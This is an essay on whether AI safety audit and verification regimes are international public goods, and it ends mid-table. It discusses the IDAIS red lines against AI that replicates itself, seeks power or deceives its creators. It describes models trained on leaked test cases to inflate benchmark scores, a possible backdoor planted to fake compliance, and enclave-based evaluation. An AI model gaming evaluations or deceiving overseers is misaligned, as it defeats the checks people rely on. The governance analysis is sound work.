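# Whether AI safety verification and audit regimes are international public goods

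## The claim that AI safety is a global public good, and the theory behind it

An AI audit regime is a set of standing rules for checking on frontier developers, the companies and state bodies that build the most capable AI models. The rules settle who examines whom, what standard they apply, who sees the result, and what follows from it. For about a decade, scientists and policy researchers have called AI safety a global public good, which in economics means something that benefits people everywhere and from which nobody can be excluded. Some of them also call the checking itself a global public good. But many existing arrangements rest on voluntary commitments, and it is unclear in what sense an audit regime is a public good if developers can leave it.

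Economists hold that nobody can opt out of consuming a public good. Their standard example is national defence. Citizens disagree about how much of it they want, but, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* points out, they all consume the same amount once the army exists. A developer that leaves an audit regime stops letting examiners in and paying its share of the bill, but its staff and owners still get whatever safety comes from auditing everyone else's models. So exit by itself doesn't count against the public-good description. It would count against that description if those who stay could exclude the leaver from the benefit.

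The defence analogy leaves out part of the harm done when a developer quits an audit regime. A citizen who dodges taxes leaves the army with slightly less money, but a developer that quits also removes its own models from scrutiny. If those models are dangerous, everyone is less safe, including the developer. A closer comparison might be a factory that removes its smoke filters and pollutes the air it shares with the town.

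### Rivalry and excludability

The theory of public goods rests on two properties. Paul Samuelson described the first in 1954, writing about goods that people enjoy in common because each person's consumption subtracts nothing from anyone else's. Economists now call such goods non-rival. Richard Musgrave added excludability in 1959. A good is non-excludable if keeping non-contributors from benefiting is impossible or prohibitively expensive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates both properties with two neighbours, Bob and Sally. If Bob eats a grain of rice, Sally can't eat it, but both of them can listen to the same Bruckner symphony. If Bob pays for a streetlight, he can't stop Sally from walking home by its light.

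Goods fall into four kinds, depending on whether they are rival and whether they are excludable. A private good is both. Members can share a club good without using it up, and they can shut non-members out. Use depletes a common-pool good, and it is hard to keep people from using it. A public good is neither rival nor excludable. The everyday examples in the table follow *Market successes and failures*, a unit of CORE Econ's free economics textbook. The international examples come from *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, a March 2025 paper by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues.

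| Kind of good | Rival? | Excludable? | Everyday example | International example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private good | Yes | Yes | A loaf of bread | A cross-border oil reserve |
| Club good | No | Yes | A film in an uncrowded cinema | A satellite network |
| Common-pool good | Yes | No | Common grazing land | Ocean fish stocks |
| Public good | No | No | Street lighting | A stable climate |

CORE Econ uses "public good" more broadly, treating non-rivalry as the primary property and calling club goods "excludable public goods". An audit regime that shut out outsiders could still be a public good under that definition, and much of the argument about AI would disappear. The usual definition in economics requires both non-rivalry and non-excludability, which makes the claim about AI worth testing. Charging for a non-rival good creates the same practical problem under either definition. Serving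 one more user costs nothing, so any price that pays for the good also turns away people the provider could have served for free.

Rivalry and excludability both come in degrees. A swimming pool is non-rival when it has only a few swimmers, but becomes rival as it gets crowded. Excludability can differ between people at the same event. In Mancur Olson's example of a parade, people in the stands pay for their seats, while residents of tall buildings along the route watch for free.

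Whether exclusion is possible often depends on law and technology. Anyone with a receiver could once pick up a radio broadcast, but digital transmission let broadcasters lock out people who hadn't paid. A fence around a field serves mostly as a notice of what the courts will enforce. Harold Demsetz argued in 1964 that cars, too, would become non-excludable if locks cost enough or the government stopped prosecuting theft. Tyler Cowen credits Boudewijn Bouckaert with the suggestion that public supply makes some goods public, because once a government gives a good away, nobody has a reason to invent a way to exclude people who don't pay.

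Whether audit findings are excludable therefore depends partly on the rules lawmakers write. The findings are non-excludable if a legislature orders auditors to publish them, but excludable if it lets the developer keep the report confidential.

### What makes a public good international

A public good is international, or global, when its benefits cross borders. Firefighters in Lower Manhattan don't protect the Bronx, and an army protects one country, but measures against climate change benefit everyone. The reach of a good matters because of free-riding, which means benefiting from a good without contributing to it. A government can use taxes to make people within its own country contribute, but it has no such power over other countries.

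Economists call the opposite of a public good a public bad, and the term fits some AI risks. Air pollution is a public bad because one person's exposure to it does not reduce anyone else's. A bad can become excludable if people gain a way to protect themselves from it, as CORE Econ suggests happened with polio once a vaccine existed. A catastrophe caused by an AI system that had escaped human control would be a nearly pure global bad, whereas a hiring tool that mistreats applicants in one country would not. The word "global" therefore fits the worst risks much better than the everyday ones, and Blomquist and colleagues accept that many safety problems appear first at a local or regional level.

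A country may benefit from an agreement it does not belong to. *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), by the UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence, reports that seven countries were party to all of seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN, while 118 were party to none. The absence of those 118 countries raises a serious concern about fairness, but whether they also miss out on any safety the initiatives produce depends on what kind of good that safety is.

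### Evaluation, audit, verification and emergency response

Writers on AI often blur four terms for checking models and for what follows the checks. An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do. One kind is red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. *Strengthening global AI safety*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, describes a regional red-teaming challenge organised by Singapore. Experts from Southeast Asian countries, China, India, Japan and South Korea tested advanced models for regional values and languages.

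An audit is broader, with an outside body assessing a developer's systems and practices using access to non-public information. Before a model's release, an auditor might interview safety staff and read internal test records to check whether they support what the company has announced.

Verification means confirming that a party is keeping a rule, or that its claim is true, with evidence that does not depend on that party's word alone. For example, if a government declares the size of a training run, a rival government can verify the declaration by checking it against readings from tamper-resistant devices on the AI chips. A developer that tests its own model and reports the score has carried out an evaluation, but this is not verification for outsiders, who have only the developer's word for the result.

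Emergency response is what authorities and developers do when something has gone wrong or is about to. For example, a national authority might learn that a model is running outside its permitted environment, have it shut down, and alert its counterparts abroad under a plan they agreed on beforehand.

### Where the claim came from

The oldest of the texts that make the claim is an essay published on 8 August 2016 by AI Impacts (2016), a research project on the future of AI. The essay describes "friendly AI", meaning safe superintelligence deployed for the benefit of humanity, as a global public good. It uses a scheme from the economist Scott Barrett, who sorts global public goods by how countries' efforts combine to produce them. Under this scheme, friendly AI has several parts. One successful effort might be enough to solve the technical problem of control, much as one country could deflect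 an asteroid for everybody. Stopping governments from seizing the benefits for their own side requires restraint by all of them, as with the non-use of nuclear weapons. Since no world government exists to supply either part, the essay suggests treaties and a taboo like the one around nuclear weapons.

The argument is weak on excludability. The author's chief fear is that whoever controls a superintelligence will keep its benefits for one country or faction, which would make those benefits excludable. Friendly AI counts as a public good only because it is defined as serving all of humanity. The underlying technology could just as well be a club good with very few members.

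At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2024, Chinese government and academic institutions released a working report called *AI Safety as Global Public Goods*. A later paper by Blomquist and colleagues describes the good as governance capability, meaning know-how and shared frameworks that countries can learn from one another, as they have in nuclear safety and aviation. Their account groups safety with reliability and fairness. It probably draws on some inside knowledge, because two of the paper's co-authors, Kai Jia of Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Jing Zhao of Tsinghua University, are almost certainly the K. Jia and J. Zhao listed as authors on the working report.

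### The Venice statement

The fullest programme came two months later from the third meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), held in Venice from 6 to 8 September 2024. The dialogues bring together senior AI scientists from China and the West. Stuart Russell, Andrew Yao, Yoshua Bengio and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu, convened the meeting. Geoffrey Hinton and governance scholars such as Xue Lan of Tsinghua took part. According to the organisers' account, *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*, former heads of state joined the later sessions. Gardels, in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, compared the dialogues to the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War helped prepare the ground for nuclear arms control.

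IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) makes the claim in one sentence. The signatories reasoned that loss of human control or malicious use could be catastrophic for all of humanity, and that the global nature of these risks "makes it necessary to recognize AI safety as a global public good". This infers a public good from a public bad, and the inference is sound as far as it goes, because if a harm would reach everyone, so does its absence. But it doesn't show that the means of preventing the harm are public goods too, since the tests, auditors and chips can all belong to somebody.

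The signatories made three proposals. Under one of them, the emergency preparedness agreements, an international body would convene national AI safety authorities, which would commit to registering models, reporting incidents, setting tripwires and drawing up contingency plans. Later the body might set standards for verification, and governments might enforce them by making access to their markets conditional on compliance. Because governments can shut developers out of their markets, the signatories were proposing to use an excludable good to support a public one.

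Under the safety assurance framework, developers would have to demonstrate to their domestic authority that their systems will not cross red lines set at an earlier IDAIS meeting in Beijing. The red lines cover AI that replicates or improves itself autonomously, seeks power, deceives its creators, or helps people build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks. Limited testing would be enough for models below an "early-warning threshold" of capability. Above it, developers would have to provide a safety case, which IDAIS describes as a quantitative analysis that would convince the scientific community that the design is safe. Independent auditors with access to staff, systems and records would check developers' claims before deployment, and monitoring would continue afterwards. States could run different versions of the framework but should work towards recognising each other's.

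The remaining proposal is for research, and it contains most of the statement's material on verification. New international funds would pay for methods that let a state check a developer's evaluation results, and confirm that the promised safeguards are in place, without exposing secrets. States might eventually use the same methods on each other. The signatories had in mind a mixture of independent audits, audit trails in software and mechanisms built into AI chips. Copies of the statement differ on how large the funds should become. In the text that Gardels printed, they should grow to a third of AI research and development, while the archived text from IDAIS has "a significant fraction".

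In the statement, the signatories call AI safety a public good. They do not use that term for audits or verification, which are among the ways states would achieve AI safety.

### Knowledge, or AI itself

Within about two weeks of Venice, the phrase had been applied to two other things. The UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence recommended an international scientific panel on AI, partly modeled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Its members argued that pooling scientific knowledge works best at the global level, where it enables "joint investment in a global public good", the good being the knowledge itself. The executive summary mentions verification and emergency response only among the "harder functions" that AI might one day require, if it comes to need more resources and authority than the members were proposing.

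*The Manhattan Declaration on Inclusive Global Scientific Understanding of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) came next. According to Mila, the Quebec AI institute, 21 researchers and policy experts signed it on 22 September. The third of its ten points is headed "Fostering AI as a global public good" and applies the term to the technology itself, specifically to AI systems that serve health and education and respect human rights.

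This version fits the economist's definition worst, because developers can sell access to their models or refuse it. Blomquist and colleagues note that the Biden administration's moves in January 2025 to restrict the transfer of AI technology could divide the world into "haves" and "have-nots". Bengio co-sponsored the Manhattan Declaration a fortnight after he helped convene the Venice dialogue, and he may well think both AI and AI safety are public goods. But they are different goods, and a policy that spreads AI as widely as possible can conflict with one that keeps dangerous capabilities contained.

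Some writers have since used "public good" even more loosely. *解读完善全球人工智能治理体系的重要路径*, a 2026 commentary by 江 (Jiang) from Fudan University on China's plans for global AI governance, presents regional application centres and training programmes as ways for China to contribute "public goods". The offer includes 5,000 training opportunities for developing countries. Under the economic definition, a place on a course is a private good, because each person who takes one leaves one fewer for others. "Public good" here means roughly a service that a state provides to others.

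### Comparing the claims

Blomquist and colleagues compare the four texts from 2024. Their classification does not always match the claim's original wording.

| Text | Date | What its authors called the public good | How Blomquist and colleagues classify the good |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | August 2016 | Friendly AI | Outside their comparison |
| Chinese working report | July 2024 | AI safety (in the title) | Governance capabilities and shared knowledge |
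| IDAIS | September 2024 | AI safety | Safety measures and verification protocols |
| UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence | September 2024 | Pooled scientific knowledge | Several things, among them knowledge, standards and capacity |
| *The Manhattan Declaration on Inclusive Global Scientific Understanding of Artificial Intelligence* | September 2024 | AI itself | Scientific knowledge and cooperation |

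Interpreting the Manhattan Declaration as a claim about knowledge fits the document as a whole, though not the heading where the phrase appears. The interpretation of the Venice text matters more. Blomquist and colleagues take the scientists to be treating safety protocols and verification mechanisms themselves as non-rival and non-excludable, like clean air, but the text doesn't go that far. The idea that verification is itself a public good seems to come more from this later interpretation than from the scientists who signed the text.

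The sixteen co-authors work at institutions that include Oxford, the Carnegie Endowment, Concordia AI in Beijing and two Chinese universities, and they note that not all of them agree with every point. They endorse no policy and do not choose among the framings. They add other candidates suggested by participants in a December 2024 workshop: human agency, a commons of safety knowledge, and AI systems that serve humanity's interests.

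They add to the theory a distinction between a core good and the tools that produce it. A world without AI catastrophes may be non-rival and non-excludable, even though the computing power, money and specialists needed to achieve it are rival and excludable. The same distinction applies to institutions. They see protocols for responding to an incident as strong candidates for public goods, since any country can adopt them without weakening another country's protocols, but the expertise to carry them out may be rival and, for a time, excludable.

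They also describe a "safety-capability paradox". Some safety work makes AI systems more capable, so a state that shares it may strengthen a competitor. Better tools for interpreting a model's inner workings, for example, could improve oversight but also enable riskier applications. They consider testing protocols and incident plans easier to separate from capabilities. Ordinary frameworks for assessing safety are also separable in their view, but those that depend on sophisticated AI reasoning are entangled with capabilities.

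Several of the objections they record concern the political effects of calling AI safety a global public good. The label may make it easier for the few developers and states that create most of the risk to treat safety as everyone's responsibility. Developing countries may hear it as a demand that they slow down, as many did in the climate negotiations. Companies that expect to have to share their safety advances may invest less in them. The worry about diluted responsibility is a fair one about rhetoric, but it doesn't affect whether safety is a public good. Calling clean air a public good describes who benefits from it, and is compatible with holding that polluters should pay for it.

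The paper does not settle the status of verification. Under the technical-safety framing, Blomquist and colleagues list verification mechanisms among the things the world needs access to, and verification protocols among the tools for achieving that access. In their research agenda, they ask how monitoring and transparency systems should be classified, and whether they work differently at national and global levels. They also ask whether patents and trade secrets might make the benefits of a testing framework excludable while its failures harm people everywhere. For example, a company can keep a test suite to itself, but if the suite misses a dangerous capability, people who never had access to the suite may be harmed.

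## Which parts of an audit regime everyone shares, and which can be withheld or used up

Whether an audit regime is a public good depends on which of five things one means: the lower risk of catastrophe, the audit methods, the auditors' service, their findings, or the certificate (which may take the form of membership in a scheme). Suppose an outside body examines a developer's new model before release. The auditors bring tests and checking software, spend several weeks on the work and write a report. If they are satisfied, the developer gets a certificate to show its customers. If they find a dangerous flaw that the developer then fixes, everyone in the world is slightly safer.

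| Part | Does one party's use leave less for others? | Can anyone keep outsiders from it? | Kind of good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower risk of catastrophe | No. One person's safety takes nothing from another's. | No. A catastrophe that doesn't happen spares contributors and non-contributors alike. | Public good |
| Methods (tests, protocols, checking tools) | Mostly no, since any number of auditors can follow the same protocol. Secret tests are the exception, because they lose value as developers learn what is in them. | Yes, until someone publishes them. | Public good if published, club good if auditors share them privately |
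| Service (auditors' time, computing power, access) | Yes. A specialist at one company can't spend the same week at another. | Yes. Auditors can turn down a client, and developers can refuse access. | Private good |
| Findings | No. A second reader takes nothing from the first. | Yes if the report stays confidential, no once it is public. | Club good or public good, depending on the disclosure rules |
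| Certificate or membership | Not as proof of meeting a standard. As an advantage over competitors, yes, because the advantage shrinks when more of them qualify. | Yes. The issuer can refuse or revoke it. | Club good, partly rival |

Only the lower risk of catastrophe is non-rival and non-excludable whatever the rules are. Methods and findings can be too, but only if someone publishes them.

Even the lower risk that audits bring is not always a public good, because auditors look for more than catastrophes. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that audits cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of models or data, and social harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. An AI-assisted bioweapon would hurt people who had never used the model, so preventing one is a public good. Emotional dependence mostly harms a product's own users. A developer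 that reduces it after an audit protects its own customers but not the users of an unaudited competitor, so this kind of safety is closer to a private good.

Developers also share a reputation. The 2008 milk scandal in China made consumers distrust many companies for years, and Brundage and colleagues think one serious AI failure could similarly damage the whole industry. A developer therefore benefits from its competitors' audits even if nobody audits its own models.

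### Tests that disclosure uses up

Many AI safety tests consist of a set of prompts and a way of grading the answers. To test a proprietary model, an evaluator usually sends the prompts through the developer's own interface, so the developer receives them in plain text. The prompts may then end up in the training data of a later model, by design or by accident. That model will score well whether or not it has the property the evaluators wanted to measure. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) compares such a model to a student who has seen the exam questions in advance.

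*First, do NOHARM* (2025), a medical safety benchmark, measured how much seeing test cases in advance can raise scores. It released 30% of its cases, withheld the other 70%, and tested two systems built to exploit the released ones. One was a commercial model that received the released cases and the experts' recommendations alongside each question. The other was a small open model further trained on 330 examples. Both scored almost perfectly on the released cases and clearly worse on the private ones. Because these systems were designed to cheat, the results probably overstate the effect of an accidental leak, but accidental leaks seem to be common. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing et al., 2026) cites a 2024 study that found strong evidence of leaked test data in about half of the 31 models it covered.

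Auditors can run a secret test any number of times without using it up if they keep it to themselves, but it can lose most of its value after one leak to a developer. How rival the test is therefore depends on how auditors run it. Each run that shows the prompts to another developer leaves a slightly worse test for the next auditor. If auditors never reveal the prompts, the test is a club good that they can share indefinitely.

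If the developer under examination has access to the test, the score becomes much less useful to everyone who relies on it. The test should therefore be withheld from the developer, even though the usual advice is to give non-rival goods away because an extra user takes nothing from the others.

Benchmarks vary in how much their builders keep secret. *Charting the European LLM Benchmarking Landscape* (2025) distinguishes tests that are fully public, tests whose questions are public but whose answers are not, tests open only to researchers, and closed tests. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), builders commonly pair a public set for developers to experiment on with a private set, and they often update the samples to keep the benchmark useful. Someone therefore has to keep writing new questions as the old ones are used up.

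Keeping a test set secret doesn't guarantee a meaningful score. The survey *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) points out that secrecy closes only one route to inflated results. An AI agent might still come across test material while taking the test. Even an uncontaminated score is hard to interpret if the evaluators don't report how hard they tried to draw out the model's best performance.

Some tests need to be secret for a reason other than preventing cheating. Harack (2026) notes in *AI Verification* that a test of what a model knows about biological weapons may itself have to contain such knowledge. Publishing that test would undermine the safety it is meant to protect.

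### The case for publishing tests anyway

Jake Taylor, who set up the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, wants the centre to publish evaluations of frontier models. In *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, Taylor (2026) answers the worry that publication would make evaluations easier to evade with an example from cryptography. The algorithms that protect federal computer systems are public, and NIST, the US standards agency, developed its standards for resisting quantum computers in the open. Taylor credits that openness for people's trust in the standards. His other example is a set of mathematical results from an OpenAI model, which came with proofs that a computer can check, so anyone can download them and verify them within minutes.

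Unlike most AI safety tests, both examples remain reliable when people know how they work. A valid proof stays valid however much its author knew about the checker, and a good cipher stays secure when attackers know the algorithm, because only the key has to be secret. In a test for dangerous behaviour, auditors use a sample of situations to infer how the model will act in others, and training the model on that sample makes the inference unreliable. Taylor's argument therefore works where passing a check amounts to having the property in question, but not for sampled tests. Auditors can still publish what a sampled test measures and how they grade it while keeping the questions secret.

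Taylor would run the public evaluations alongside a classified process. He calls the classified benchmark of cyber capability in Executive Order 14409 a good first step. The US government uses this benchmark to define a "covered frontier model", but foreign governments and the public can't inspect it. The method is therefore almost entirely excludable, whatever it contributes to everyone's safety.

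### Safety methods that also improve capabilities

States have a further reason to withhold safety methods from each other, because some of these methods also improve capabilities. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's judgements of their answers, has improved both safety and performance. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, examined how much this overlap should worry a state that is considering working with a rival. For each of four research areas, they asked whether cooperation might advance dangerous capabilities in general, help the rival catch up, expose sensitive information, or create an opening for sabotage.

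| Area | Could sharing improve capabilities? | Other dangers | Difficulty of cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification research | Rarely, if it only confirms known facts, such as how much computing power a training run used | Partners may learn about hardware and security, or plant a backdoor that lets them fake compliance | Lower |
| Protocols | Hardly, since they write down what all parties already know | States may bend standards to suit their own interests | Lower |
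| Infrastructure | Yes, because general software and computing power serve many purposes | Tampering, misuse and exposure of national systems | Higher |
| Evaluation methods | Yes, through techniques for drawing out a model's best performance | Tests of cyber or weapons abilities may reveal secrets | Higher |

Evaluators need techniques that draw out a model's best performance because they want to know the most it could do in the wrong hands. One early technique was to tell the model to "think step by step", which improved its results on many tasks. Bucknall and colleagues point out that some developers have since built that instruction into their reasoning models. The technique was therefore useful both for evaluating safety and for improving capabilities. A precise test of a dangerous ability creates a similar problem, because anyone trying to build a system with that ability can use the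 test to measure progress.

Blomquist and colleagues seem less worried about evaluation. They regard testing protocols as separable from capabilities, along with shutdown mechanisms, access controls and tools for detecting harmful content. They list technical alignment research, reliability improvements and methods for overseeing AI systems at scale as entangled with capabilities. In practice the two groups probably disagree less than their lists suggest. A protocol that sets when to test a model and who sees the result reveals little, though the techniques that make the test demanding reveal more.

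A state that shares a method knows as much as it did before, so the knowledge is non-rival. But sharing can shrink its lead over a competitor, which is rival because whatever the competitor gains, the state loses. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonation. Bucknall and colleagues attribute this partly to the simplicity of the early devices, which American officials could explain without compromising weapons secrets. A safer Soviet arsenal also made Americans safer, so the United States benefited while giving up very little of its lead. AI safety methods will be easiest to share when they are simple enough to explain without compromising secrets and when a competitor's use of them also makes the sharing state safer.

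### Auditors' time and access to models

Publishing all the protocols would not increase the number of people who can apply them. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that a light audit lasting a few weeks to a few months costs $300,000 to $600,000, a deeper audit costs $1 million or more, and continuous scrutiny with specialised technical checks costs several million dollars a year.

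These sums are small for frontier developers, so the shortage of qualified people probably limits audits more than money does. An audit may require expertise in AI evaluation, information security, corporate governance and sometimes biological weapons. Many of the people who know frontier AI best own shares in the companies that build it. Brundage and colleagues would bar them from leading audits of companies whose shares they hold, but would let them take other roles if they disclosed their holdings, because excluding them altogether might leave too few auditors. They also suggest training academics to do some of the work. Until there are more auditors, a new audit takes people away from an existing one, and a law requiring many audits at once would lead to delays or rushed work.

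Software can relieve some of the shortage. Auditors can copy an automated check at almost no cost, though each run still takes computing power. Brundage and colleagues expect automation to lower prices but add that auditors may have good reason to spend the savings on more thorough checks as the stakes rise.

Access to a model is harder to classify than an auditor's time. Examining a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, leaves them unchanged. But each additional person or computer with access makes theft more likely, so access is rival to the extent that it is risky. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) gives three reasons developers guard their weights: advanced models cost tens of millions of dollars to train, thieves could misuse them, and governments increasingly regard their security as a national concern. An outside evaluator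 could keep a benchmark secret from the developer by running it on their own copy of the weights. But according to Trask, Messing and colleagues, no outside evaluator appears ever to have received an unprotected copy of a frontier model's weights for this purpose.

### Who sees the findings

An audit report is non-rival, and whoever controls it can decide who gets to read it. Brundage and colleagues recommend producing several versions. The company's board, its executives and in some cases regulators would receive the full text. Other employees and relevant government bodies could read a lightly redacted version. The public would get a summary of the audit's scope, conclusions and level of assurance, with a statement from the auditor that the summary is fair. The audit's conclusions would then be a public good, but the evidence for them would remain a club good.

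If auditors withhold their evidence, outsiders have to trust their judgement about what it shows. But publishing all of it can be dangerous. Defenders and attackers can both read a description of how to bypass a model's safeguards without using it up, but the defenders lose their head start once attackers have read it. Auditors may therefore want to tell the developer first and publish the details after it has fixed the flaw.

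Findings also go out of date, in some cases within days or weeks, because developers keep changing their systems. This doesn't make findings rival, because they age whether or not anyone uses them. But each published report supplies the good only briefly, so somebody has to pay for the next one.

### What a certificate is worth

A certificate informs customers only if the issuer would refuse it to a developer that failed the audit. It can be informative even if every developer passes. Every airline pilot has a licence, for example, but passengers still have reason to care about licensing because they know an incompetent applicant would not get one. The same condition applies to membership in a scheme. If a developer can join just by signing a form, customers can't infer from its membership that it met a safety standard.

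Brundage and colleagues write that without a credible certificate, buyers can't tell careful developers who pay for safety work from less careful ones who make the same claims without paying for it. A certificate that auditors can withdraw helps buyers tell them apart, and insurers can offer better terms to businesses that use audited models.

As more developers earn a certificate, public trust in the industry should rise, which helps all of them. But each holder's advantage over its competitors shrinks, and it disappears if every competitor qualifies. A developer that wants a trustworthy industry should therefore welcome new holders, while one competing for government contracts may prefer to be the only holder.

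### How an outsider can run a secret test on a secret model

Privacy-preserving computation offers a way out of the standoff between evaluators and developers. It lets one party run an agreed program on another's private data and learn only the result. The most practical version relies on a secure enclave, a processor that shields its work even from the machine's owner. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into the chip, and the chip encrypts everything in memory with keys that never leave it. The chip also produces a signed fingerprint of the software it is running. Anyone who has read the software can compute the expected fingerprint and compare the two.

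In the standard illustration, two millionaires want to know which of them is richer without revealing their bank balances. They agree on a short program that compares two numbers, reports which is larger and deletes both. Each checks the enclave's fingerprint to make sure it is running only this program. Then they send in their balances and learn the answer.

In 2024 the non-profit OpenMined tried the same idea on an AI evaluation with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, describe the procedure, which went roughly as follows:

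1. Anthropic put a model on its own server and the institute put a set of test questions on another. Each side also supplied a mock version of its asset, with the same format but invented content.
2. A researcher wrote the evaluation program using only the mock versions, then submitted it with policies on how it could use the real assets and who could see the output.
3. Staff on both sides read the program and the policies. They could also check the enclave's fingerprint for themselves. Nothing could run until both sides had approved.
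4. The model and the questions travelled over encrypted channels to the enclave, which ran the approved program.
5. The enclave released the result to the authorised researcher. It then erased what it held and shut down.

The approval in step 3 matters as much as the encryption. An enclave runs whatever program the parties accept, and a carelessly written program could print out the test questions along with the score. The whole process lasted 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Moving the assets, running the test and returning the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, and people spent the rest agreeing on what to run.

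The demonstration used GPT-2, an old model that anyone can download, and five rows of a public biology dataset as stand-ins for confidential assets. The researcher could also see the model's full architecture, which a developer would normally want to hide. Harack wrote in April 2026 that the approach "could be applied at scale today". That claim looks premature, because OpenMined concedes in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that the 2024 test missed its central milestone, protecting confidential assets that the two sides really owned.

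A pilot that Google DeepMind announced in August 2026 came much closer. AVERI, an AI auditing research institute, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with prompts that no model had ever processed, from the reserve set of a benchmark by the industry consortium MLCommons. Singapore's AI safety institute ran its own private prompts about harmful content in a Singaporean context. The evaluators could not see the model's weights, and the design kept their prompts and the model's responses from Google.

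Using real assets created a new problem, because the code that runs a proprietary model can also contain trade secrets. The proposed solution is to let each side black out parts of its code if software confirms that the hidden parts call only approved functions, none of which can send data out of the enclave. Google's code relied on proprietary functions that the team could not replace in time, so AVERI accepted the arrangement without being able to inspect all of the code. Google's services also signed and verified the report on what the enclave was running. An enclave's protection depends on the cloud provider and the chip maker not colluding against its users, and here the cloud provider was the company being examined. AVERI's prompts were much better protected than they would have been through the ordinary interface, but their secrecy still depended partly on trust in Google.

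The model ran on a single graphics processor, and larger models will need secure clusters of them. Further trials seem likely because NIST has also agreed to work with OpenMined on evaluations that protect both developers and the owners of test data.

### How far exclusion is a choice of design

Before enclaves, testing a proprietary model required either the evaluator to expose the questions or the developer to expose the weights. With a working enclave, neither has to. If a test never leaks, running it doesn't make it less useful for later audits. Tighter exclusion therefore removes the rivalry, and auditors in many countries could run the same secret test on many models.

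The design also lets the parties choose who sees the findings. When they submit their code, they decide whether one or both of them will receive the result. They could also agree to send it to a regulator or publish it. This weakens a common argument for confidential audits, since a developer can reveal how its model scored without revealing how the model works.

But an enclave controls only who receives a result first. It can't stop a recipient from passing the result on or force a reluctant one to publish it, so who else sees it still depends mostly on contracts and disclosure laws. Harack considers commercial enclaves probably good enough for commercial models, but doubts that they would withstand a determined attack by a state such as the United States or China. That doubt is one reason for proposals to check sensitive claims in jointly supervised data centres.

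Enclaves don't make auditors less scarce, and for now they add to the work. Drawing on the 2024 trial, Trask, Messing and colleagues identify the main bottleneck as the human effort of reaching legal agreements and reviewing code, rather than computing power. Enclaves also can't limit the benefit of a lower risk of catastrophe to the people who paid for it.

### What a public end implies about the means

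Blomquist and colleagues distinguish a core good from the tools that produce it. If they are right, tools that can be withheld can still produce a good that no one can be excluded from. For example, rivalry between states may lead governments to keep safety techniques secret, but this excludes others only from the techniques, not from the resulting safety.

The argument is sound, and it also applies to ordinary public goods. An army that provides national defence uses up fuel, employs soldiers who can't be deployed elsewhere at the same time, and keeps its plans secret. Defence is still a public good, and nobody concludes from this that the plans should be published.

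Yet Blomquist and colleagues come close to that inference when they write in their introduction that calling AI safety a global public good would imply that the knowledge, measures and practices behind it should be universally accessible. This doesn't follow, given their own distinction between safety and the tools for achieving it. Secret test questions are among the measures that make AI systems safer, and universal access would ruin them.

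If the aim of an audit regime is to lower a risk that everyone shares, it should withhold information only when doing so makes people safer. Keeping test questions secret meets this standard, and so does guarding model weights, as long as auditors can examine the model by other means. Withholding a report on a flaw from competitors whose models probably share it fails the standard. The company that commissioned the audit may prefer secrecy to protect its reputation, but the flaw would probably remain in its competitors' systems.

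The standard is useful only if the regime lowers the risk, and calling safety a public good is no evidence that it does. The enclave trials showed that an outsider can test a model without seeing inside it, but they were not designed to show that such tests prevent catastrophes. An audit that misses a dangerous flaw still takes up the auditors' time and may earn the developer a certificate. People who trust that certificate may then be less careful with the model than they would have been without an audit.

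## Free-riding, and how the contributions of developers and states combine

A lower risk of catastrophe protects everyone, whether or not they helped to reduce it, so every developer and every state can hope that others will contribute instead. Economists have a rule for how much of such a good people should provide, and they predict that people will provide less than that if each decides alone.

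Paul Samuelson's rule is to keep providing more until the benefits of one further unit, added up over everyone who enjoys it, equal the cost of that unit:

MB₁ + MB₂ + … + MBₙ = MC

The lecture notes *Public Goods and Private Goods* derive the rule for Cecil and Dorothy, who are choosing the size of the flat they share. Suppose Cecil would pay $40 a month for an extra square metre and Dorothy would pay $30. They should take the extra space if it costs less than $70 a month, even if neither would pay for it alone. The benefits add up because both live in the same flat.

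Suppose that each of ten developers can pay 10 (in millions of dollars) for outside checks on its own models. The checks make everyone a little safer, and that safety is worth 3 to each of the ten, including the developer that paid. One developer's checks therefore bring the group 30 for a cost of 10, so by Samuelson's rule all ten should pay. If they do, each receives 30, spends 10 and gains 20. But a developer that pays alone loses 7, and one that holds out while the other nine pay gains 27. Each developer is 7 better off holding out whatever the others do, so nobody pays if each decides for itself.

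If each round of checking costs 10 and is worth less than the one before, ten developers acting as a group should continue until another round would be worth only 1 to each of them, while a developer deciding alone would stop once another round was worth less than 10 to itself. Even if the ten agreed on what was best for the industry, they would buy too little checking, because they wouldn't count its value to people who don't own an AI company.

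### Sum, weakest link and best shot

The example assumes that contributions are added together. In *From weakest-link to best-shot*, Hirshleifer (1983) pointed out that they often combine in other ways. The table applies three combination rules to developers' contributions of 8, 8 and 3.

| Rule | Formula | Amount everyone gets | Closest match in AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | X = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ | 19 | Verification coverage |
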